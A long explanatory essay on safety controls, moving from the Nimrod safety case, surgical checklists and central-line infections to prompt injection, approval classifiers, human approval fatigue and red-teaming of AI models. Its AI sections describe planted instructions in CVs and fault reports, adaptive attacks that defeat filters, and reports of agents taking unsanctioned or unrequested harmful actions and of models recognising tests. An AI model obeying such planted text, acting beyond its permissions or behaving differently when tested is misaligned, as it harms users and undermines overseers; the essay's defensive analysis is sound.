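The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave examined it in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints his summary, in which he finds that three organisations failed to do their part.

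| Organisation | Its task | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards | Left 40 per cent of them "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including the pipe, and did not tell its customer how many remained |
| The ministry's project team | Check BAE's work and judge the remaining risks | Did not read the reports carefully, and later graded the pipe hazard "Tolerable" |
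| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Give independent advice | Approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

The analysts had therefore listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, numbering it H73. According to Army Technology, the project team's leader later said that they had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

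In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that officials signed off the supposedly complete Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write it, and few people there knew it existed. In his review, he blamed a widespread belief that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flights was "safe anyway", which reduced the exercise to paperwork. Chalmers had similarly relied on a clean record.

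The review found that BAE deliberately withheld the number of unresolved hazards at the handover meetings, which is worse than cargo-cult compliance. The ministry's staff and QinetiQ are better examples of cargo-cult compliance, because they took part in a review meant to find mistakes but never did the reading that could have revealed any.

Some safety engineers think safety cases themselves encourage this sort of failure. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, examines safety cases in the narrow sense of arguments for why a system is safe. Her main objection is confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that something is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. In a mailing-list message headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argues that reviewers have the same bias, and that without a way to counter it, detailed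 rules drawn from past accidents would work better. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that a strong regulator should challenge the argument, as offshore regulators do in Britain and Australia. He says that Leveson gives no support for her claim that the offshore industry has had much higher accident rates under safety cases. Detailed rules also imply that a company that follows them will be safe, which is just as hard to prove. Wilkinson helped to develop the British offshore system, so he is not a neutral judge.

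The Nimrod case does not clearly support either side. Bias is not needed to explain QinetiQ's failure, because a reviewer who has not opened the reports has no evidence to misjudge. But its involvement also shows that appointing an independent challenger is not enough. The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway supports Leveson's argument much better, although people who follow detailed rules can make the same assumption, as the Board of Trade did with lifeboats.

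Hawkins proposes that engineers look for challenges to each claim as they write it, asking whether any evidence contradicts the claim and whether their evidence really supports it. For the Nimrod, 30 years without a fire caused by fuel meeting a hot pipe was weak support for the claim that the two would not meet, because the fleet had a history of fuel leaks and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in 2004. Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to keep them, but to write them in-house, shorten them and rename them "risk cases". He also wanted maintainers and operators to have a major role.

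Nobody has shown that safety cases reduce accidents more than other methods would. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work at the University of York, a centre of research on the method, admit in *Safety Cases* (2020) that the evidence for its value is poor. A 2003 research review for the British safety regulator, cited by Wilkinson, found good support for the view that the offshore rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. These improvements may have prevented accidents, but nobody knows how many.

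### The surgical checklist

Accident inquiries are good at explaining how a safeguard failed, but they leave out the ships and aircraft on which the same safeguard was adequate. Investigators also know the outcome, and Rae and Alexander (2017) warn in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* that signs of danger that look obvious afterwards may have looked insignificant at the time. Surgery provides a better test because researchers can count the outcomes for every patient.

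The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which a team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks that the patient has had antibiotics if needed, and counts the instruments and sponges. Some items prevent a specific mistake. Others, such as introducing everyone by name, should make it easier for a nurse to speak up.

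*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) examined what happened after the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
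|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in rich and poor countries | 101, in one Canadian province |
| Comparison | Before and after, with no separate control group | Three months before and three months after, with no separate control group |
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Evidence of use | Staff completed all six measured safety steps for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Hospitals reported using a checklist in more than 90% of operations |
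| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

In the eight hospitals, deaths fell by nearly half. The changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance.

Both studies have weaknesses. The eight hospitals had volunteered, their staff knew researchers were watching, and other improvements might have happened meanwhile. A drop of nearly half is also surprisingly large when more than four patients in ten still missed at least one of the six steps. Ontario's study was much larger and reflects what happens when an authority tells every hospital to adopt a checklist, but three months is a short time for surgeons to change how they work.

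Ontario's death rate was already low, which limited how many lives a checklist could save, but this does not fully explain the result. With more than 200,000 operations, the study could easily have detected a halving of the death rate. Its margin of error runs from a reduction of about 20 per cent in the odds of death to an increase of 3 per cent. Even a modest benefit would matter, since the observed drop of 0.06 percentage points, if real, would mean about 64 fewer deaths in the three months after the change.

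Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, offered a simpler explanation in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study. He thought many teams had probably not used the checklist, whatever their hospitals reported. He also pointed out that ticking the items does not reduce complications, but doing what they describe might.

Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating rooms, so they could not test this, but evidence from England makes it believable. For *Compliance and quality of administration of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in the operating theatre* (2013), Pickering and colleagues watched 294 operations in five hospitals. Teams attempted the check before the first cut in 87 per cent of operations, but gave all the required information in only 55 per cent of those attempts. They attempted the final check in 9 per cent of operations.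 A hospital that counted only whether somebody had started the list could record most of these operations as compliant.

Ontario's result therefore has two possible explanations, both consistent with a reported compliance rate above 90 per cent. Staff may have ticked boxes without making the checks, which would be policy–practice decoupling, and the hospitals would have needed training and observation. Or staff may have made the checks properly but patients did no better, which would be means–ends decoupling, and the province would have needed a different measure.

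Later studies mostly favour the checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial that introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, which could have been chance. The random order makes it less likely that a general improvement explains the drop in complications.

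*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) compared 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a checklist programme with 44 that did not. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent in the hospitals that completed the programme and rose from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent in the others. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may also be better managed, which could explain some of the difference.

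Ramsay and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland by use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, used national records from 2000 to 2014. Deaths among surgical patients had hardly changed before Scotland introduced the checklist, then fell, and the researchers estimated the reduction at about 37 per cent. They found no similar trend among other patients. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, so other measures may have caused some of the reduction.

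These studies suggest that the checklist can work when hospitals give staff time and help to adopt it. Requiring hospitals to report compliance produced no measurable benefit within three months. No trial has tested this directly by randomly assigning some hospitals to a mandate alone and others to a mandate with training.

### Central lines in Michigan and England

A central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein, often in the neck or chest, to give drugs and monitor a patient. Bacteria can travel along it into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes a programme in 103 intensive care units, almost all in Michigan, that promoted five practices: washing hands, covering the patient and staff with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing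 lines the patient no longer needs.

Each practice blocks a known route to infection, so the programme had a clear control objective. Units also put the supplies on one cart so staff did not have to collect them from several places. Nurses used a checklist and could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Every unit received regular reports of its own infection rate.

Infections fell from an average of 7.7 per 1,000 days of line use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. Units that kept reporting averaged 1.1 after about three years, according to a 2010 follow-up by the same group. The early study had no control group, and a few units with many infections raised the starting average, while the typical unit began with 2.7.

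England tried to reproduce this success between 2009 and 2011 in a programme called Matching Michigan. *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion et al., 2013) reports that average infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days of line use, very close to Michigan's figure. But units joined in stages, and infections were also falling in those that had not yet started. The researchers therefore attributed much of the improvement to a wider decline in hospital infections, and could not show that the programme had caused the improvement.

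The five practices may still have worked in England. Many units had adopted them during earlier national campaigns, so the programme had less to add. A new programme's effect is hard to detect against a falling trend, even if the practices it promotes caused that trend.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues looked for other reasons by observing and interviewing staff at 19 English units for their ethnographic study *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013). Some units used the programme to change how they worked, but many changed little. Staff often saw it as another government initiative after years of infection targets, and some suspected that officials would use their data to judge them. The Michigan programme had grown through a voluntary network of hospitals. Their earlier study, *Explaining Michigan* (2011), argued that this network created pressure from respected colleagues and persuaded staff that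 infections were a problem they could solve.

The English units also counted infections differently from one another. In *What Counts?* (2012), Dixon-Woods and colleagues found little deliberate cheating, but units took blood samples in different circumstances and interpreted the definitions in their own ways. A unit that tests fewer patients will report fewer infections, so even a number that appears to measure harm needs checking.

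The explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after they knew the results, and Michigan and England differed in many other ways. It suggests that a hospital copying only the checklist may leave out much of what made it work, since the cart, the nurse's authority and the monthly figures were just as important to the design.

### How far the comparison reaches

In all these cases, it was easier to see that something had been done than whether it had worked. Owners could count boats, Occidental could file permits, the ministry could hold a finished safety case, and Ontario could publish compliance rates. None of this showed whether the hazard was under control. The people who could have supplied that information often had no part in the decision. Mechanics at the Nimrod base, for example, knew how the aircraft leaked, but nobody asked them to help write its safety case.

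The cases also needed different fixes. The Board of Trade had to rewrite its rule, while Occidental had to make people follow a rule that was mostly sound.

The comparison with security fails because attackers adapt to controls, while accidents do not. Bacteria can become resistant to a drug, but if a hospital keeps them out of the skin around a catheter, they do not plan another way in. An attacker blocked at a company's login page may instead send its staff a fake invoice.

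Evidence therefore lasts longer in surgery than in security, where a trial of a control can soon go out of date. Infections in Michigan were still low after three years, and a hospital could reasonably expect cleaning the skin to keep helping for many more. A company testing a security control also has to measure its total losses, because a fall in one kind of attack may only mean that attackers have changed their method.

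The difference is smaller for the indiscriminate scanning that Cyber Essentials helps to stop, because criminals who scan this way move on when they find a fault repaired. It is greatest where an attacker can study a particular company. Nobody was trying to trick the night shift on Piper Alpha into starting the pump, but someone who wants a company's AI agent to delete a database can plant an instruction written so that the agent's summary looks routine to a tired employee.

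## Controls borrowed from ordinary software and applied to AI

Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for an AI system, resembles SQL injection, a problem that web developers solved years ago. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that this resemblance is dangerous. He had noticed that many security professionals with web experience misunderstood prompt injection because they assumed the two problems were the same. Organisations have carried over to AI the defences against SQL injection, testing against a list of known attacks, and asking a person to approve each action. All three controls work in ordinary software under conditions that AI systems often fail to meet.

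### Filtering the input

SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into the command "find the customer with this name". A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run their own command. Attackers have used this method, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years to copy or alter entire databases through web forms.

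Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, while filtering out suspicious characters helps only a little. The programmer sends the database a command with a gap where the customer's name belongs. The database interprets the command without the name, then treats whatever fills the gap as a value to search for. If a visitor types a command there, the database searches for a customer whose name matches that text. This works without having to recognise the attack, so it stops new attacks as well as old ones. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare on websites after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults.

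A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The program that uses it joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text into one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose AI system scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that instructs the system to approve it, and the model may follow that sentence just as it follows the recruiter's instructions. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give the recruiter's instructions priority, which makes the model less likely to obey the candidate but cannot rule it out.

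An input filter blocks incoming text that looks like an attack. Filters work well on a date field, because a programmer can define every valid date and reject everything else. Nobody can define the valid contents of an email that way, and many legitimate emails contain instructions. For example, a server-repair agent should expect fault reports to include requests like "Please restart the payment server." David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

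A rule such as "validate all inputs" can lose its original purpose when a company applies it to an AI product. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NCSC and four agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, recommends input validation and prompt-injection filters for agents. It also says strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks. A company that copies the recommendation into its policy but leaves out "partially" may think the controls eliminate those risks, and an auditor who finds the filter running will have no reason to disagree.

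A filter can still stop attackers who reuse familiar wording, and it slows down the rest. An attacker will probably need several tries, so David C recommends logging failed actions, which may reveal an attack before it succeeds. He warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

David C's main advice is to limit the damage. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can use every tool the model controls. He likes a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is to cut a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the server-repair agent could do only what the company would let a stranger do while it handles a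 stranger's fault report.

An agent with only a stranger's privileges can repair little, so a useful system has to separate reading from acting. David C cites a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone, and another reads the outside text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary code then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data came from before passing it on. This restores some of the separation between instructions and data that SQL has, but the agent can no longer freely change its plan in response to what it reads.

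Official advice has since put more weight on containment. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC told organisations in May 2026 not to deploy an agent whose actions they cannot understand, monitor or contain. It published interim advice in August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists its main recommendations as human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says work on prompt injection is continuing, and also suggests that companies deploying agents use sandboxes and restrict access.

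David C bases his argument on how models work rather than on a count of breaches, and the wave of attacks he fears is still a forecast. Even if he is wrong, restricting an agent's permissions is worthwhile because it also limits the damage from accidental mistakes.

### Passing a fixed set of attacks

When programmers fix a bug, they often add a test that repeats the input that triggered it. The test is good evidence because ordinary software usually gives the same result for the same input, so a program that passes today should pass tomorrow. Virus scanners similarly check files against a list of known malware, which catches a lot of it because many criminals send the same file to thousands of people.

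A company that sells a filter for AI systems can produce a similar figure by running it on a collection of known attacks. Suppose that the filter blocks 99 per cent of them. If q is the chance that one attempt gets through and n is the number of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 per cent, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99 per cent chance in 500. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker learns nothing from failure. Attempts that resemble each other will succeed less often, and the defender may notice and block the sender. But an attacker who studies which attempts fail can do much better. Once an attacker finds wording that works, the filter's average performance against other people's attacks no longer matters, and the same wording may work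 against every customer who bought the filter.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences usually failed, although the original papers had reported failure rates near zero for the majority of the 12.

Claude Code is a tool in which Anthropic's Claude models write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting that replaces most requests for approval with a classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6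 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's coding tool.

Trajectory Labs did not show Anthropic the scenarios, so Anthropic could not train its classifier to pass them. But the testers had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the systems in the test. Ten runs of one scenario also provide much less information than ten different scenarios. If the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones and each gave a single result, zero failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent.

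The test provides even less evidence about the classifier itself. Without any permission checks, the latest Claude models failed only 0.09 per cent of the time, or about once in 1,100 attempts, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The result is evidence about how the whole product handles this set of attacks, and a company could not use it to justify installing a similar classifier on a weaker model.

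A second test came closer to measuring how well the classifier catches new attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This is good evidence that the improvement was more than memorisation. But because Apollo tested both versions on the same hidden attacks, the result does not show how well the new version would catch attacks designed to defeat it.

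A fixed test set is still useful. It can show that an update has made a filter worse or that one product is much weaker than another, and a filter that passes will probably stop attackers who copy published methods. Buyers also have a new way to judge testing firms. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security firms, has launched a standard requiring firms that test AI systems to demonstrate their methods and technical ability to an independent assessor. The accreditation covers the testing firm, so a customer still has to ask what the firm tried against a particular product.

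### Asking a person to approve

Banks often require a second employee to approve a large payment, and many software teams have a colleague review each change. The second person can catch an error or fraud if they see the payment for themselves, understand it, have time to think and are free to refuse. It also helps if such requests are rare.

AI agents can make far more requests than a person can consider carefully. A developer who uses Claude Code with manual approval may face dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic earlier reported that users approve 93 per cent of these requests, a figure that Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites as a sign that manual approval isn't working. By August 2026 Anthropic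 put the figure at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review on its own, since most requests are probably harmless and ought to be approved. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than requests. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

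Anthropic's controlled study is much more informative. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier. Its totals produce this table:

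| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. They refused about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Combining the testers' refusals with the classifier's would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone.

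The study's limits favour the classifier. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so they may have been less careful than people at work. A classifier can also score well by blocking too much, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands this one would have blocked. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, because business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes. Even so, these limits are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 14 and 89 per cent. The study is a useful model for other companies, which could test their own approvers with harmless planted requests.

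Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. These figures are for harm at a level of severity that included deleting rows from a live database. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen auto mode for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

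Psychologists found a related problem long before AI agents existed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated monitoring task an automated aid that was usually right. These participants did worse than those without the aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its mistaken advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. This tendency to trust a machine over other evidence is called automation bias. Anthropic's study did not separate automation bias from boredom or fatigue, although the decline over long sessions suggests that fatigue played a part.

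In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and argued that requiring it can itself do harm. He argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overruling it, so the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. An official who would have rejected a system may accept it because a person will check its decisions, and when it causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

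Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. For the company with the server-repair agent, this would mean testing the approval step before using it to justify giving the agent access to the database. Green was writing about government decisions. His argument about whether people catch errors has more evidence behind it than his argument that a promise of oversight persuades officials to accept systems they would otherwise refuse, because the first is much easier to measure.

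Some agencies recommend human approval without using it to justify risky systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve an agent's high-stakes actions, although they admit that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. Under this advice, approval is one of several protections around a system that should not be able to do much damage anyway.

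Approval can also make clear who is responsible. DIGIT reports that for higher-risk uses the NCSC wants named people or groups to be responsible for an agent's activity, alongside technically enforced controls. A named person has a reason to notice trouble and the authority to stop the agent. This is fair only if they can see what the agent is doing, because otherwise naming them mainly helps investigators assign blame.

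People do stop some errors. The testers in Anthropic's study refused 143 dangerous commands, and a company with no other protection would be better off with human review than without it. According to *Cyber roundup*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the UK's AI Security Institute identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage in an incident involving its test agents. The AI Security Institute had not restricted the agents' access to the open internet. One incident cannot show how often people catch problems, but it counts against removing human review altogether.

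Several designs aim to save people's attention for decisions where it can help:

- **Fewer requests.** Auto mode lets most actions through and returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
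- **A sandbox.** An agent that cannot reach anything valuable needs little approval. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.
- **Approval according to risk.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents should agree on an action of moderate risk, and that a person should also approve a high-risk one. Agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, however.
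- **Better information.** Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Anthropic's classifier receives a report of which files have changed. A human approver could use the same report.
- **Undoing mistakes.** The agencies also recommend ways to return a system to an earlier state, which help even when the approver was wrong.

Without such changes, many people avoid the requests on their own. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. In those sessions, the failure has become policy–practice decoupling, and a classifier that runs by default is better than no check. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

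### An audit of three AI frameworks

A company looking for better controls may turn to a general framework for AI. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines three that organisations use as security guides: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; a toolkit from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO); and ALTAI, a European Union checklist for assessing whether AI is trustworthy.

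Five researchers adapted the line-by-line method that Stevens and colleagues had used on older standards. They rated each security concern they found for probability and severity, then combined the two ratings into one of four levels, from low to extremely high. Four industry experts reviewed a selection that favoured the more serious concerns. The researchers accepted a concern if at least three of the experts agreed with it.

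The study's main figure is a "compliance-security gap" for each framework.

| | NIST framework | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns found | 78 | 30 | 28 |
| – Under-defined process | 32 | 9 | 19 |
| – Ambiguous specification | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| – Data vulnerability | 16 | 11 | 4 |
| – Unenforceable control | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Rated high or extremely high | 49 (63%) | 19 (63%) | 17 (61%) |
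| Published gap | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |

The abstract says that the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". The study defines this gap as the share of the researchers' concerns that they rated high or extremely high. They did not list the risks to AI systems and check how many the framework covers. Under this definition, a document with a single serious fault would have a gap of 100 per cent, while one with 50 serious and 50 minor faults would have a gap of 50 per cent.

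The published gaps also do not match the study's counts of serious concerns, which give almost the same share for every framework. The study uses numerical cut-offs for the gap and a risk matrix for the counts, which might explain the mismatch. But its discussion section gives another figure for the NIST gap, 56.41 per cent, and one of its tables swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. The ranking that puts the ICO toolkit last is therefore unreliable, and the ratings are not precise enough to justify the decimal places.

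The ratings are also matters of judgement, as the study admits. Its researchers agreed closely on which passages were a concern, with scores of 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they read the documents similarly, but not that the faults would lead to breaches. The study's example incidents don't show that either. They include the 2015 theft of records from the insurer Anthem and the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, both of which happened before any of these frameworks existed.

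The individual examples are more convincing than the percentages. The NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the ICO toolkit asks for "appropriate" technical measures against bias. Two companies could follow the same guidance and end up with very different protection. The researchers also objected that the toolkit's advice to consult a data-protection officer was unenforceable, but changed their minds after experts explained that a company could document the consultation. Such a record makes the consultation easy to audit, but does not show that the officer's advice was sound or that anyone followed it.

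The study acknowledges that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were not designed mainly for security, so the stronger criticism is of organisations that use them for that purpose.

Newer documents are more specific about security. David C matches his advice to a baseline AI security standard from ETSI, a European standards body, and the NCSC has since referred organisations to a newer ETSI standard, EN 304 223. In describing that standard's practices, the NCSC recommends giving an agent the least access it needs for the shortest possible time. An engineer can test that by trying to make the agent open a file it does not need. The "robust input validation" recommended by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners has no such test, because it is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" measures.

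The agencies describe the standards for AI agents as immature, and the NCSC is still preparing formal guidance to replace its August advice. *AI Security Priorities*, from July 2026, lists AI security standards as work still to do. These standards would identify which parts of an AI system need protection, what threatens each part, and how much protection is enough. For prompt injection, how much protection is enough is the hardest of these to specify, because no filter or approval step yet has a known failure rate against an attacker who adapts.

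## AI developers' own tests and the audits now required by law

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for danger before release, largely under rules they wrote themselves. Most of the big developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. A developer typically measures what the model can do, has people attack it, scores it on standard safety tests and gives some outsiders early access. Managers then decide whether to release it. These steps protect the public only if some result would lead the managers to delay or refuse the release.

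| Step | Finding that ought to stop the release | Why testers might miss it or managers ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model can do a task that the framework treats as dangerous | Testers did not get the model to do its best |
| Red-teaming | An attack obtains dangerous help, and the developer cannot prevent it | Testers had little time and chose easy targets |
| Safety benchmarks | The score is worse than a limit set in advance | Nobody set a limit, or the score measures something else |
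| Outside testing | Testers find a danger that the developer missed | Testers have limited access and no power over the release |

Many capability tests are meant to rule out a danger. Testers choose a task that any dangerous model could do, such as a simple hacking exercise, and if the model fails, they conclude that it could not carry out a real attack. This reasoning works only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, gives the example of Meta, which had argued that its tests ruled out dangerous cyber capabilities. Performance on one set of those tests later rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Meta's tests had therefore not shown that the model was safe, although it turned out not to be dangerous.

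How a developer counts attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of whether a model could do AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If a framework set the limit at 0.5, the model would exceed it only when several attempts were allowed.

Outsiders often cannot check such choices. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats, and Amazon said it had done some red-teaming of its Nova models, but *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that neither shared the results. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that models are getting better at recognising tests, which makes a pass weaker evidence because a model may behave differently once people are using it.

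### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. A 2023 US executive order mentioned it eight times but did not specify which problems it should find or what developers should do about them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic attempt to find out what developers were doing under that name. They examined public reports of six exercises: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of two versions of Claude, and tests of various models by visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference.

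Testers found harmful behaviour in all six cases, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The exercises may still have been useful, because a developer can fix a problem and then release the model safely. But the public reports often gave too little detail to show whether the developer had fixed anything. Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company offers reassurance simply by saying it did the exercise.

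They also found that the choice of testers affected which risks the tests revealed. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to repeat attacks that worked easily, so more complicated risks could go untested. Experts usually had more time, and two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. A company's own team has conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually can't enforce it.

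Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers on red-teaming and similar attacks. They classed 69 as dealing only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 as dealing only with risks that everyone agrees are harmful, such as leaking private information. They thought researchers were putting too much effort into behaviour that may be acceptable in some contexts. Their division is debatable, however, because they put bomb-building instructions in the disputed group. Many people would consider those a more serious risk than some of the agreed ones.

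The six cases came from a search of reports and news stories, and the researchers acknowledge that developers may do more careful work in private. They also credit red-teaming with revealing harmful behaviour that more systematic methods missed. They want developers to keep doing it, but to answer certain questions before and after each exercise: what level of risk is acceptable, who will fix the problems, and how anyone will know that the fix worked. Answering the first question in advance at least defines a result that should stop a release.

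By 2026 red-teaming included large simulated tests of AI agents. In summer 2026 Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek, to look for harmful behaviour. Specialist firms such as Gray Swan in Pittsburgh also attack models before release. The methods are still unsettled. After earlier tests of its own models and OpenAI's, Anthropic called the science of testing a model's intentions and behaviour "new and far from mature", and noted that companies publish much of this work late or not at all.

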